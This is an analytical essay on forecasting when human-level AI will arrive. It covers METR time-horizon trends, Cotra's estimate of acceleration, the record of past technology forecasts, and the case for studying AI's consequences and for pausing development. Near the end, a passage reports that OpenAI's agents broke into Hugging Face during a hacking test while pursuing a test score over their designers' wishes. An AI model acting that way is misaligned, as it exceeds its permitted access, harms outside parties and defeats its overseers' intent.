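| 2024 onwards | 89 days | 1.7 years | Early 2028 |

These dates assume that the horizon was 16 hours in May 2026 and that the doubling time stays constant. If the horizon was actually 8 or 32 hours, the dates would shift by one doubling time, or three to six and a half months. An error in the doubling time matters more, and the doubling time is uncertain even within one period. METR's confidence interval for the data since 2023 runs from 107 to 161 days, so seven doublings could take 2.0 to 3.1 years.

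A steady pace is a big assumption. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from May 2024, had a time horizon of about five minutes, so horizons have doubled seven or eight times since then. The fastest extrapolation assumes about as many doublings again. The best-known success of trend extrapolation in AI was much less ambitious. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher et al.) describes how Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, in 1995, plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965 and correctly predicted that one would overtake Garry Kasparov in 1997. They had 30 years of data and looked two years ahead. They also knew what rating a program needed to reach, whereas nobody knows what time horizon would amount to human-level AI.

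METR warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable, because its tests contain too few tasks that the best models fail. None of the roughly 230 tasks takes a person more than 30 hours, so a 2,000-hour horizon is over 60 times longer than anything METR had tested. Estimates near the top of the range can also fall when a model's results improve. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, 2026) recalculated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 as if the model had never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes, which cut its 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9. Failures on easy tasks flatten the fitted curve, and a flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. Leaving out the public tasks cut the horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because Opus 4.6 did very well on a few public machine-learning problems.

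In November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues published results on much longer tasks. According to Newsroom America, some abilities were still improving exponentially, so the trend did not end at the length of the longest earlier tasks.

### Did progress speed up in 2024?

METR suspected as early as March 2025 that time horizons had begun to grow faster in 2024. Later data support this, but the choice of tasks accounts for some of the apparent speed. When METR revised its tasks in January 2026, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, and the estimate since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, even though most of the models were the same. The time horizon of one version of GPT-4 dropped from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, while GPT-5's rose from 138 minutes to 214, so the measured growth between them was faster.

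The lengths of the longest tasks are another weak point. METR measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. In January 2026, METR published a warning from one of its researchers, Tom Cunningham, that if those estimates are systematically wrong, it could be misjudging how much progress accelerated in 2025. Lee thinks the latest part of the acceleration could be a statistical artefact.

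Equal multiples of task length may also differ in how hard they are to achieve. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming they are equally hard. He found that tasks taking people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking two minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

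The best models passed through that easy stretch between 2023 and early 2025, so both of METR's faster doubling times include it. A rough way to leave it out is to start with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a 60-minute horizon in February 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 320 minutes nine months later, a doubling about every 113 days. That is slower than the 89-day doubling time but much faster than the 196-day one. This estimate relies on only two models, each with a wide margin of error.

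Epoch AI's index also rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. This support is only partly independent, because both organisations test many of the same models on similar problems. Progress on these problems probably did speed up, but the 89-day doubling time may well exaggerate how much.

Whether the faster pace will last depends partly on its cause. Newsroom America attributes recent gains in coding and mathematics to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts and works best when a computer can check the answer. If progress sped up partly because companies were rapidly shifting computing power to this method, that part of the speedup will fade once they have little left to shift.

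### The shape of the curve

METR uses a constant doubling time because it fits the data up to March 2025 better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which would reach infinity at a finite date. It doesn't use an S-curve because growth in time horizons hasn't slowed yet. METR says that without a slowdown, small differences in the data would give very different estimates of where growth levels off. The early part of an S-curve looks almost exactly like an exponential, so the good fit is not evidence that growth will continue.

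Growth could also get faster. An AI that could do any task a person can, however long the task, would have an infinite time horizon, which doubling at a constant rate would never produce. Suppose the next doubling takes 131 days and each one after that takes 10% less time than the last. Seven doublings would take 1.9 years, and the horizon would become infinite after 3.6 years. If each doubling took 10% longer instead, seven would take 3.4 years and the horizon would always be finite. A dozen noisy measurements aren't enough to distinguish these cases reliably.

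The choice strongly affects forecasts. A METR researcher said in January 2026 that changing this one setting in the AI Futures Project's model could move the arrival of an AI that automates coding from 2028 to 2050.

### Forecasts from a single year

Some newer forecasts extend even shorter trends. METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) then calculated how much AI must be helping Anthropic's researchers. Models improve through better methods and more computing power for training. If computing power grows at its old rate, methods have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast as before for the overall speed of progress to double.

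Researchers need both labour and experiments to find better methods. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, in which case

speed of improvement in methods ∝ √(labour × computing power for experiments)

Making methods improve two to three times as fast with the same computing power would take four to nine times as much labour. She raises this to about ten, because researchers would use up the easier ideas sooner. She writes that if each gain keeps speeding up the next, the "naive extrapolation" implies superintelligence within a year.

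This result depends heavily on her formula. If labour counted for two-thirds and computing power for one-third, methods could improve two to three times as fast with only 2.8 to 5.2 times the labour. The acceleration had lasted about a year at one company, and Anthropic had removed most of the evidence for what caused it from METR's report.

Lifland and colleagues extrapolated several trends to estimate when AI will be able to replace a company's human researchers. Anthropic employees' estimates of their own productivity gave mid-2028, the share of the company's research tasks that AI had automated gave late 2027, and a method based on the ECI gave July to December 2027. The agreement between these estimates is weaker confirmation than it may seem, because they draw largely on data from the same company over the same short period, and one misleading year at Anthropic could make all three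 wrong.

### From long tasks to human-level AI

Even a correct forecast of a 2,000-hour horizon would not be a forecast of human-level AI. METR's tasks are self-contained, while most projects that take people months involve working with others. METR's researcher asks whether a three-year horizon would mean that an AI can do a three-year project with the feedback a manager would normally give, or with no help at all. METR had no tasks that required going back and forth with a person, so its data don't support one reading over the other.

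Doubling the horizon doesn't double the amount of work AI can take over. An AI that needs help half as often will probably get stuck in more complicated ways, and a person may need longer to help it each time.

AI is also much further along in some kinds of work than in others. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to activities such as self-driving and using a computer, though often with weaker data. METR found similar exponential growth, but horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter on visual computer tasks than on software. That gap is five to seven doublings, or about two years at 131 days per doubling. A METR researcher put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes, compared with about two hours for software. If human-level AI has to do nearly everything people do, its date depends on the slowest important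 skill, and software may be among the fastest.

Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* argued in 2025 that METR's study was not evidence for AGI within five years and, if anything, counted against the most aggressive forecasts. Horizons then grew about sixfold in the nine months after the study, when a seven-month doubling time would have given less than 2.5-fold growth, and this weakens the case against those forecasts. The study still isn't evidence for AGI within five years, because faster growth on METR's tasks doesn't show how much of people's work those tasks represent.

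### How accurate are long-range technology forecasts?

Forecasts for other technologies give a longer record. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) reported that expert judges thought fewer than half had come true on time, but that about 80% of those in computing and communications had. If "very likely" meant a chance of at least 80%, Kahn and Wiener were well calibrated in that field and badly overconfident elsewhere.

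Albright credited the better result to steady, long-running improvements in components such as computer chips. That is encouraging for extrapolating trends, but not necessarily for forecasting human-level AI. In the same decade, Simon and Minsky were far too optimistic about what programs would do, even though computers kept getting faster.

Military forecasts show a similar difference between fields. In *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) assessed predictions from the 1990s about military technology in 2020. They judged the predictions quite accurate overall, and found that those about gathering and processing information were significantly more accurate than those about physical effects, such as the effects of weapons.

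*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) found that longer-range forecasts were less accurate. Quantitative methods were best for predicting when something would happen, while experts were better at predicting whether it would happen at all. Predicted dates were about as likely to be too late as too early, so the record gives no general reason to shift predicted AI dates earlier or later.

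These results are less informative than they look. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), Muehlhauser concluded that it was hard to learn much from past long-range forecasting exercises, because many forecasts were too vague to score, few came with probabilities, and there was usually no simple baseline to compare them with. Without a baseline, a list of forecasts that is 80% right could reflect either great insight or easy questions.

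### Nuclear energy and flight

People who think human-level AI could arrive with little warning often point to two inventions that experts dismissed shortly before they worked. On 12 September 1933 *The Times* reported the physicist Ernest Rutherford as saying that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine". Leo Szilard read about the speech and thought of the nuclear chain reaction while crossing a London street. In some versions of the story this happened within a day.

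Rutherford's remark is well documented, but he was discussing experiments that fired particles at atoms and used far more energy than they released. He was right that those were a hopeless source of power. John Jenkin (2011) argues in *Atomic Energy is "Moonshine"* that Rutherford took the possibility of atomic power more seriously in private and advised a senior British official to keep an eye on it. Szilard told the story about the street himself, decades later, and his account doesn't say it happened the next day.

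Szilard quickly had the idea of a chain reaction, but he didn't know which element would sustain one. Chemists in Berlin discovered that uranium could be split in December 1938, and Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago produced the first sustained chain reaction in December 1942, nine years after Rutherford's speech. Physicists following the field had nearly four years between the discovery and the reactor to change their minds.

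The story about flight comes from Wilbur Wright, who said in a 1908 speech in Paris that he had told his brother Orville in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years. The brothers flew in December 1903. In a later patent case, he remembered saying "not within our lifetime", and in another version he said a thousand years. All of these recollections date from after the brothers' success. He made the remark on the way home from a disappointing season of glider tests, so it may have reflected his mood more than a considered forecast. But in every version, a leading expert thought flight was a very long way off about two years before he achieved it.

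These examples are hand-picked, and people rarely retell the stories of experts who called something impossible and were right. Experts have also been too optimistic, as when the physicist Homi Bhabha predicted in 1955 that scientists would learn to control fusion energy within two decades. The anecdotes show that experts can be wrong about an invention even when it is close, but not how often this happens.

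*Discontinuous progress in history* (2020), a wider and more helpful search by AI Impacts, examined 37 technological trends and found ten events, including the first nuclear weapons, that each produced more than a century of progress at the previous rate in one jump. Sudden jumps do happen, but AI Impacts deliberately looked for trends where they seemed likely, so an ordinary sample of 37 would probably contain far fewer than ten.

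### Will there be a warning that everyone accepts?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about risks from AI since the early 2000s, used the stories about Wright and Fermi in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). He argued that no event before AGI will make people generally agree that it is close. There could still be evidence, but he thought it wouldn't settle the matter for everyone at once.

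The comparison with a fire alarm comes from a 1968 psychology experiment in which Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where people were filling in questionnaires. Of those who were alone, 75% reported the smoke. When two actors in the room ignored it, only 10% did. Yudkowsky thinks that people in a smoky room look to others to see whether it is acceptable to react, and that an alarm matters mainly because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it. He expected AI researchers to keep saying that AGI was decades away until very late, because they judge its difficulty by how hard things are with their current tools.

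He also described asking a panel of prominent researchers to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. One was confident that AI wouldn't reach 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, which test whether a system can work out what a pronoun refers to. AI reached about 90% in 2019, slightly after the two years had passed, so the prediction held. People who were sure that AGI was far off had trouble naming a much easier task that AI was also far from doing.

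The events of November 2026 are a good test of his argument because Anthropic had defined a warning sign in advance. According to Cotra, the threshold in the company's policy is met when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the reason. Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the Anthropic report, thought the company had already crossed it. Forecasters still disagreed. The AI Futures Project moved its dates earlier, while Naam argued the same month that forecasts of this kind were badly wrong.

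This is roughly what Yudkowsky predicted. But if human-level AI turns out to be decades away, the sceptics will have been right not to treat the report as an alarm. His claim is also hard to disprove before AGI arrives, since the only counterexample would be a warning that nearly everyone accepted, followed by AGI.

### Why today's dates are decades apart

Current forecasts for human-level AI range from 2027 to the middle of the century. The blogger Scott Alexander's forecast in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* is near the middle of that range. He gives AGI a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045, defining it as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs.

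| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | AI that can replace a company's human researchers | Probably in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks, able to automate all white-collar work | 35% to 65% chance before 2028 |
| Metaculus | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus | First general AI system | October 2032 |
| Astral Codex Ten | AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 2034 |
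| LEAP experts | AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in all mainly non-physical occupations, at a limited cost | 2050, if before 2100 |

Single years in the table are medians. The Metaculus dates are from July 2026, and the AI Futures Project's dates assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. The 2042 date for HLMI from AI Impacts' survey of researchers falls between the last two rows.

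The LEAP dates for AGI are conditional on it arriving before 2100. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert gave that an 80% chance and, if it happens, put the chance of AGI at 25% by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Including the chance that AGI doesn't arrive by 2100 makes the forecast later, with a probability of about 20% by 2039 and 50% by around 2057.

Definitions explain some of the range, since the same people give different dates for different milestones. The two Metaculus medians are four years apart, and the later milestone includes a robotics test, assembling a model car. Alexander gives an even chance that, once AI can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, it will actually be doing half of them within ten years. A definition based on actual use could therefore move his date from 2034 to the mid-2040s without any change in his view of the technology.

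But definitions don't explain why the AI Futures Project and LEAP are so far apart. The AI Futures Project's second milestone requires AI to beat top experts, which is harder than beating a 90th-percentile professional, as LEAP's definition requires. If the two groups agreed about everything else, the project's forecasters would expect their milestone to come later. Instead, they give it a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028, while the median LEAP expert gives LEAP's easier milestone about a 20% chance by 2039. LEAP also limits the cost and requires the system to be on sale, but those conditions are unlikely to add decades.

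New evidence explains a little more of the disagreement between forecasters, because LEAP's experts answered in April and May 2026, before METR's report on Anthropic. But Lifland's median for AI that could replace human researchers moved only from about 2030 to 2027 after the report, and he already expected much faster progress than the typical LEAP expert. Forecasters who have seen the same report and are predicting the same milestone can also be fairly close. Mowshowitz puts the chance that AI able to replace human researchers arrives in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and the AI Futures Project puts it somewhat above.

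Most of the remaining gap probably comes from how much weight people give to a few years of fast progress on tests, and how hard they expect the rest of the work to be. We will have some evidence by the end of 2027. Suppose one forecaster gives AI that beats top experts a 50% chance of arriving before 2028, and another gives it 2%. If it arrives by then, the evidence will favour the first forecaster's view by 25 to 1. If it doesn't, the evidence will favour the second forecaster's view by only about 2 to 1, so someone who started out thinking the first view three times as likely should still slightly prefer the first.

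## Does possible early arrival justify studying the consequences now?

Forecasters may not agree on when human-level AI will arrive until it does. Several philosophers and AI researchers have argued that people should study its consequences anyway, because waiting for agreement could use up the time they need. The argument has four premises:

1. Human-level AI could arrive early, within the next ten or fifteen years.
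2. Its effects would be very large, for good or ill.
3. Useful preparation takes years.
4. Once its arrival is obvious, there may be too little time left to prepare.

The possibility of early arrival is the easiest of these to defend. Even the LEAP experts' forecasts, which put the median year for AGI at 2050, imply about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. On the size of the effects, the philosopher David Chalmers lists an end to poverty and a cure for all known diseases among the possible benefits of machines far more intelligent than people, and human extinction among the dangers (Chalmers, 2010, *The Singularity*). Critics dispute the extinction scenario more than the claim that the effects would be large. There is less evidence about how long preparation takes or how much warning people will get.

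### Early arrival and rapid arrival

"Early" means soon, while "rapid" means little time passes between the first clear signs and the full effects. AI could be early but slow, matching people in 2030 and then taking decades to change the economy. It could also be late but rapid, with no clear signs until 2060 and enormous effects by 2062.

Suppose preparation takes 15 years. If human-level AI arrives in ten years, people who start today will have done two-thirds of the work by then, and people who start in five years will have done a third. If it arrives in 40 years and the signs are clear 20 years beforehand, people can safely wait for the signs. But if the signs come only two years beforehand, people who wait for them will still have 13 years of work left when it arrives. The possibility of early arrival is therefore a reason to start today. Even if arrival is decades away, people shouldn't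 wait for clear signs if those signs may come too late to finish preparing.

The mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) warned that a machine might work so fast that people would not understand what it was doing until long after it had finished, much as a car can hit a wall before the driver has time to brake. He concluded that people's understanding of their machines should develop as fast as the machines' performance.

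Some of the best-known people who supported studying the consequences in advance did not expect early arrival. Chalmers wrote in 2010 that he would be surprised by human-level AI within three decades, though he thought it more likely than not by 2100. Once human-level AI existed, he expected machines far beyond that level within decades, perhaps within years. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gave a timeline of about 80 years in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. But according to the review *Russell's Human Compatible*, he also thought superintelligent AI could arrive quite suddenly if only one conceptual breakthrough was missing.

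### When is study worth its cost?

A simple rule is that study is worth its cost *c* when

p × r × L > c

where *p* is the chance of early arrival, *L* is the loss to expect if AI arrives early and nobody has prepared, and *r* is the share of that loss that study would avert. People could also begin studying later, so *r* should count only the extra loss they avert by starting now.

Suppose a research programme costs $300 million and the loss would be $10 trillion, about a third of annual US economic output. The table shows the expected saving in millions of dollars.

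| Chance of early arrival | Study averts 0.01% of the loss | 0.1% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20 | 200 | 2,000 |
| 10% | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 50% | 500 | 5,000 | 50,000 |

With a 10% chance of early arrival, the programme is well worth $300 million if it averts 0.1% of the loss, but not if it averts 0.01%. If the chance is only 2%, the programme is still worth the money if it averts 1% of the loss.

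A tenfold change in *p* or *r* has the same effect on the saving, but in practice *r* may matter more. Someone who gives early arrival a 10% chance can't be underestimating it by more than a factor of ten, because no probability exceeds 100%. Their estimate of *r* could easily be wrong by a factor of 100, and *r* could even be negative if the research does harm. Forecasters have spent decades trying to estimate *p*, but hardly anyone has tried to measure *r*.

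Evidence of very early arrival can also raise *p* while lowering *r*. Mowshowitz writes that he hasn't seen any plan that would make things likely to go well if companies build superintelligence in 2027. If he is right and there is too little time to find one, study alone may not achieve much in that case.

Some people set *L* at the value of humanity's whole future. Almost any *p* and *r* would then justify almost any cost, but the same is true of work to prevent nuclear war, so the rule no longer helps anyone choose between the two causes. A funder with a limited budget needs to compare how much loss each averts per dollar. A commenter on *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble* makes this point against the claim that a 10% chance of transformative AI this decade is enough justification, arguing that AI safety might do more harm than good if it takes resources from nuclear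 disarmament or better international relations.

### From Good to Karnofsky

I. J. Good gave the reason to expect rapid change in his 1965 paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so each generation of machines could build a more intelligent one, leading to what he called an "intelligence explosion". The first such machine, he wrote, would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The paper opens by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early, and Good didn't conclude that people should prepare before building it.

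Chalmers wrote that if there is even a small chance of an intelligence explosion, people would do well to think about what forms it might take and whether they can influence the outcome. Nick Bostrom argued for this at much greater length in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and stated that it was "no part of the argument" that a big breakthrough was close or that anyone could predict its date.

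Critics still disputed the dates. In 2016 Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, surveyed AI researchers and found that 67.5% expected superintelligence to take more than 25 years. He called that beyond the foreseeable horizon and concluded that few experts saw AI as a threat. Dafoe and Russell (2016), in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, replied that by the same logic, people should ignore climate change. Russell himself had answered "more than 25 years" in the survey, and Bostrom thought that surveys of experts gave too little probability to late dates.

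Russell's best-known version of the argument comes from *Human Compatible*. As TIME describes it, a superior alien civilisation emails humanity to say that it will arrive in 30 to 50 years, and gets an out-of-office reply. The story makes waiting look absurd, but it assumes much of what critics dispute. The aliens have announced that they are coming and roughly when, while nobody has a reliable date for human-level AI. People could also delay AI, unlike the aliens, because they are building it themselves.

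Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, considered how strong the evidence has to be when there is no such announcement. His *Forecasting transformative AI* cites an Open Philanthropy report that estimated the chance of AGI using only how long people had worked on AI, how much they had invested and the fact that they had not yet succeeded. Its best guesses were 8% by 2036, 13% by 2060 and 20% by 2100. These aren't tiny, because AI is a young field and investment is growing fast, so the coming decades will account for a large share of all the work done on it by then.

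Karnofsky estimated the chance of AI that could automate scientific progress at more than 10%, about 50% and about two-thirds for the same years. The first figure is close to the report's 8%, so a reader could reject most of his reasoning about AI and still accept a similar figure for 2036. In the example above, at an 8% chance, the $300 million programme would justify its cost if it averted about 0.04% of the loss. Karnofsky accepted that steady economic growth, with no sign of a speed-up, was a fair reason to doubt very early dates.

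Karnofsky also argues against waiting for experts to agree. In *AI Timelines*, he points out that no established field studies when transformative AI will come, and compares waiting for one to ignoring early warnings about COVID-19. He adds that critics are more likely to find the flaws in an idea once people take it seriously. He accepts some risk of self-delusion in order to act when it matters most. This is a good defence of investigating an unproven claim, but a weaker defence of spending heavily on it, because the same argument would apply to many other unproven claims.

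### Overpopulation on Mars, and other objections

In 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese technology company Baidu, said he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns* quotes him as saying that it might be a serious problem in hundreds of years, but "it's just not productive to work on that right now".

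In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, Russell replied that the right time to start depends on both how long a solution takes and when the problem will arrive. If astronomers found an asteroid due to hit Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start working on a way to stop it. He also thought Mars was a poor comparison, because nobody is trying to move billions of people there, while companies are already spending huge sums on more capable AI. He preferred to compare AI research to a plan to move everyone to Mars without considering what they would breathe.

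Russell's reply addresses the claim that the problem is too distant, but not Ng's claim that working on it is unproductive. Engineers planning to deflect an asteroid can measure its size and path, but in 2015 nobody knew how human-level AI would work. Researchers could therefore have spent years studying the wrong kind of machine.

**Early research may be out of date by the time human-level AI arrives.** If half of what researchers learn goes out of date every five years, work done five years before human-level AI arrives will keep half its value, and work done 20 years before will keep a sixteenth. This is a reason to save some of the funding for later and to start with questions that don't depend on how the AI is designed, such as how countries could check that others are keeping an agreement. It also means that today's research is most useful if human-level AI arrives fairly soon, but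 late enough for people to use the results.

**False alarms cost credibility.** If *F* is the cost of lost trust when AI does not arrive early, study is worthwhile only when

p × r × L > c + (1 − p) × F

If early arrival has a 10% chance and the study would avert 0.1% of the loss, the $300 million programme is still worthwhile as long as *F* is below about $780 million. How researchers present their findings affects how much trust is lost if early arrival doesn't happen. A report that gives it a 10% chance will lose little trust, but one with a date in its title may lose a lot.

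The title of *AI 2027* caused this kind of argument. In a discussion under *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky (2025) complained that the title sacrificed credibility in 2027 for short-term attention. One of the scenario's authors replied that the scenario was never a confident prediction of AGI in 2027, and that the website had clearly said so. Another commenter thought the year hardly mattered, because nobody would hold the title against its authors if progress by the end of 2027 was dramatic, and calling it *AI 2029* wouldn't have helped if AI still looked like an ordinary technology.

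Warnings can also do harm when people believe them. A commenter in the same discussion recalls a private talk in 2018 whose hosts took early arrival seriously but insisted on secrecy. The hosts feared that others would conclude AI was important to get involved in, but not that it was dangerous.

**Attention goes to distant harms instead of present ones.** Ng told Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017) that hype about evil AI was covering up a much more serious problem, the loss of jobs. In a later statement to the US Senate, he said some large companies have an interest in promoting fear because it could lead to regulations that burden their open-source competitors.

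Job losses are a consequence of AI, so a programme that studies the consequences should include them. But researchers and legislators have limited time, and attention to human extinction may well leave less for employment. A company's interest in regulation doesn't make the risks false, though it is a good reason not to rely on companies to fund or carry out the research.

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on forecasts of superintelligence. They would rather make society more resilient, so that it can withstand and recover from many kinds of harm. Stronger defences against cyberattacks, for example, are useful whether human-level AI arrives in 2028 or 2060.

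This objection is strong against policies that work only if one forecast is right, but weaker against studying the consequences, since someone has to find out where society is vulnerable. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves support research on AI's risks. They disagree with Bostrom and Russell mainly about how fast AI's effects will spread. If the effects spread over decades, people can learn from early failures and recover. But if they arrive within months, as Good's argument suggests they might, there may be no time to recover, and people will have to prevent the worst failures in advance.

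### What has early analysis achieved?

One early warning has held up well. Wiener in 1960 and Russell in 2019 both worried that a machine would pursue the objective people had given it rather than the one they meant. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. Mother Jones describes this as a prominent example of models pursuing a good test score over their designers' wishes. The warning didn't depend on how the machines worked, so it still applied to language models, which neither man had in mind at the time. But foreseeing the problem didn't prevent the attack, and *r* measures only how much harm people avert.

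Early interest in AI also led some people into careers that became influential. The journalist Dylan Matthews attended a conference in 2015, was dismayed that much of the talk was about AI risk, and wrote a critical article for *Vox*. In *The AI people have been right a lot* (2026), he says he was clearly wrong. He had met Chris Olah, who more or less founded the study of what happens inside neural networks, Amanda Askell, who shaped the personality of Anthropic's Claude, and Buck Shlegeris, who founded the safety organisation Redwood Research.

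These three people were picked because they succeeded, and Matthews notes that Askell and Shlegeris were not yet working on AI safety full-time in 2015. Matthews also works for Open Philanthropy (since renamed), which has funded a lot of AI safety research. Olah went on to co-found Anthropic, so concern about AI risk helped to create one of the companies now speeding up AI development. People still disagree about whether that has made the world safer.

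Some early analysis was less useful. Good's date for an ultraintelligent machine was wrong, and humanity has so far survived without one. The most disputed case is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy. She estimated how much computing power a human-level system would need by comparing AI with the brain and with evolution, and put the median date for transformative AI at about 2050. Yudkowsky considers the method worthless. Daniel Kokotajlo recalls getting a median of about 2030 after changing the settings in her spreadsheet to ones he found more plausible, and he sees his later forecasts as building on her work. The report's structure may therefore have been more useful than its date.

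### Did late dates misdirect the money?

Yudkowsky accuses Open Philanthropy of basing its funding on the assumption that AGI would arrive late. He claims that, before ChatGPT, its decisions reflected a median estimate of at least 30 years until AGI and at most a 10% chance of AI catastrophe. He compares the effect to a ship that has hit an iceberg, where passengers are starting to head for the lifeboats when someone in an expensive suit announces a 10% chance that the ship will sink as early as next week.

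A commenter who had worked at a research centre funded by Open Philanthropy agreed that those figures roughly described its views in 2020. But several people replied that the figures had not determined where the money went. Staff often gave priority to cases where AI arrived early, because they thought those cases were easier to influence. One commenter cited a 2016 statement in which Karnofsky wrote that a chance of more than 10% within 20 years was important to how highly he ranked AI risk among the causes Open Philanthropy might fund. This is better evidence than anyone's memory, because Karnofsky wrote it long before the argument began.

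A long reply, evidently by Karnofsky, concedes that his predicted dates have changed a lot. He now puts the chance of transformative AI by about 2031 at more than 50%. But he argues that good decisions don't always require good predictions, just as a trader can make sound choices about a share without estimating the probability of every future price. He says he spent a lot of time between 2016 and 2022 asking what Open Philanthropy should do if only ten, five or three years remained. He also thinks that following the people who predicted the earliest dates would often have made its grants worse, since many of them wanted less work on policy and more money spent quickly.

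Under the decision rule, raising *p* from 10% to 50% makes study five times as valuable. If study was already worth funding at 10%, Karnofsky's error wouldn't have changed whether to fund it, but could have led him to fund too little.

Yudkowsky's more serious charge is about *r*. He thinks that when a funder says catastrophe is distant and unlikely but offers money just in case, it gets papers that do more harm than good. Researchers may tell the funder what it wants to hear, or the funder may choose people who already agree with it. But the former grantee says Open Philanthropy's staff refused to tell him their views so that he wouldn't adopt them. These accounts are mostly recollections by people who gave or wanted the money, so they don't settle what the grants achieved.

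It is also too early to say whose dates were more accurate. One commenter infers from Yudkowsky's jokes and bets a median of 2028 to 2030 for AI that could kill everyone and run the economy by itself. The commenter reckons this will prove more accurate than Cotra's forecast if such AI arrives before 2037, and less accurate otherwise. Yudkowsky replies that he had mainly said nobody knew.

### From studying AI to pausing it

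A small chance of early arrival can justify research without justifying much more expensive measures. Suppose a pause in AI development would cost $300 billion in delayed benefits, a thousand times as much as the research programme. With the same $10 trillion loss, each would have to avert at least this share of it:

| Chance of early arrival | Research costing $300 million | Pause costing $300 billion |
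|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.03% | 30% |
| 50% | 0.006% | 6% |

The research is easy to justify at either probability if it is at all useful. The case for the pause depends much more on the forecast. At 10%, the pause would have to prevent nearly a third of the loss to be justified, which is a lot to expect when some companies or countries might ignore it.

This is why METR's report on Anthropic matters more to the debate about a pause than to the case for research. After reading it, the AI Futures Project called for companies to pause or slow the development of the most advanced AI, ideally through an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher on OpenAI's board, also called for a pause, and said in a personal capacity that there was a reasonable chance of a disaster within six months, one that would kill very large numbers of people. Mother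 Jones notes that this view is unusual even among people who worry about such risks. OpenAI's smaller estimate of its own speed-up is a reason to doubt that *p* has risen as much as those calling for a pause think.

Some proposed measures could also increase the danger. The commenter who objected to relying on a 10% chance cites racing China to build advanced AI, sabotaging other countries' projects and bombing data centres. For measures like these, *r* may be negative, and a higher chance of early arrival would then weaken the case for them.

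Mowshowitz thinks a plan is bad if it assumes more time than a 2027 arrival would allow, and also bad if it fails when AI takes longer. Research on how to verify a pause does fairly well by both standards. If AI arrives late, little money is lost, and if evidence of early arrival gets stronger, governments will have a better idea of whether a pause could work before they have to decide on one.
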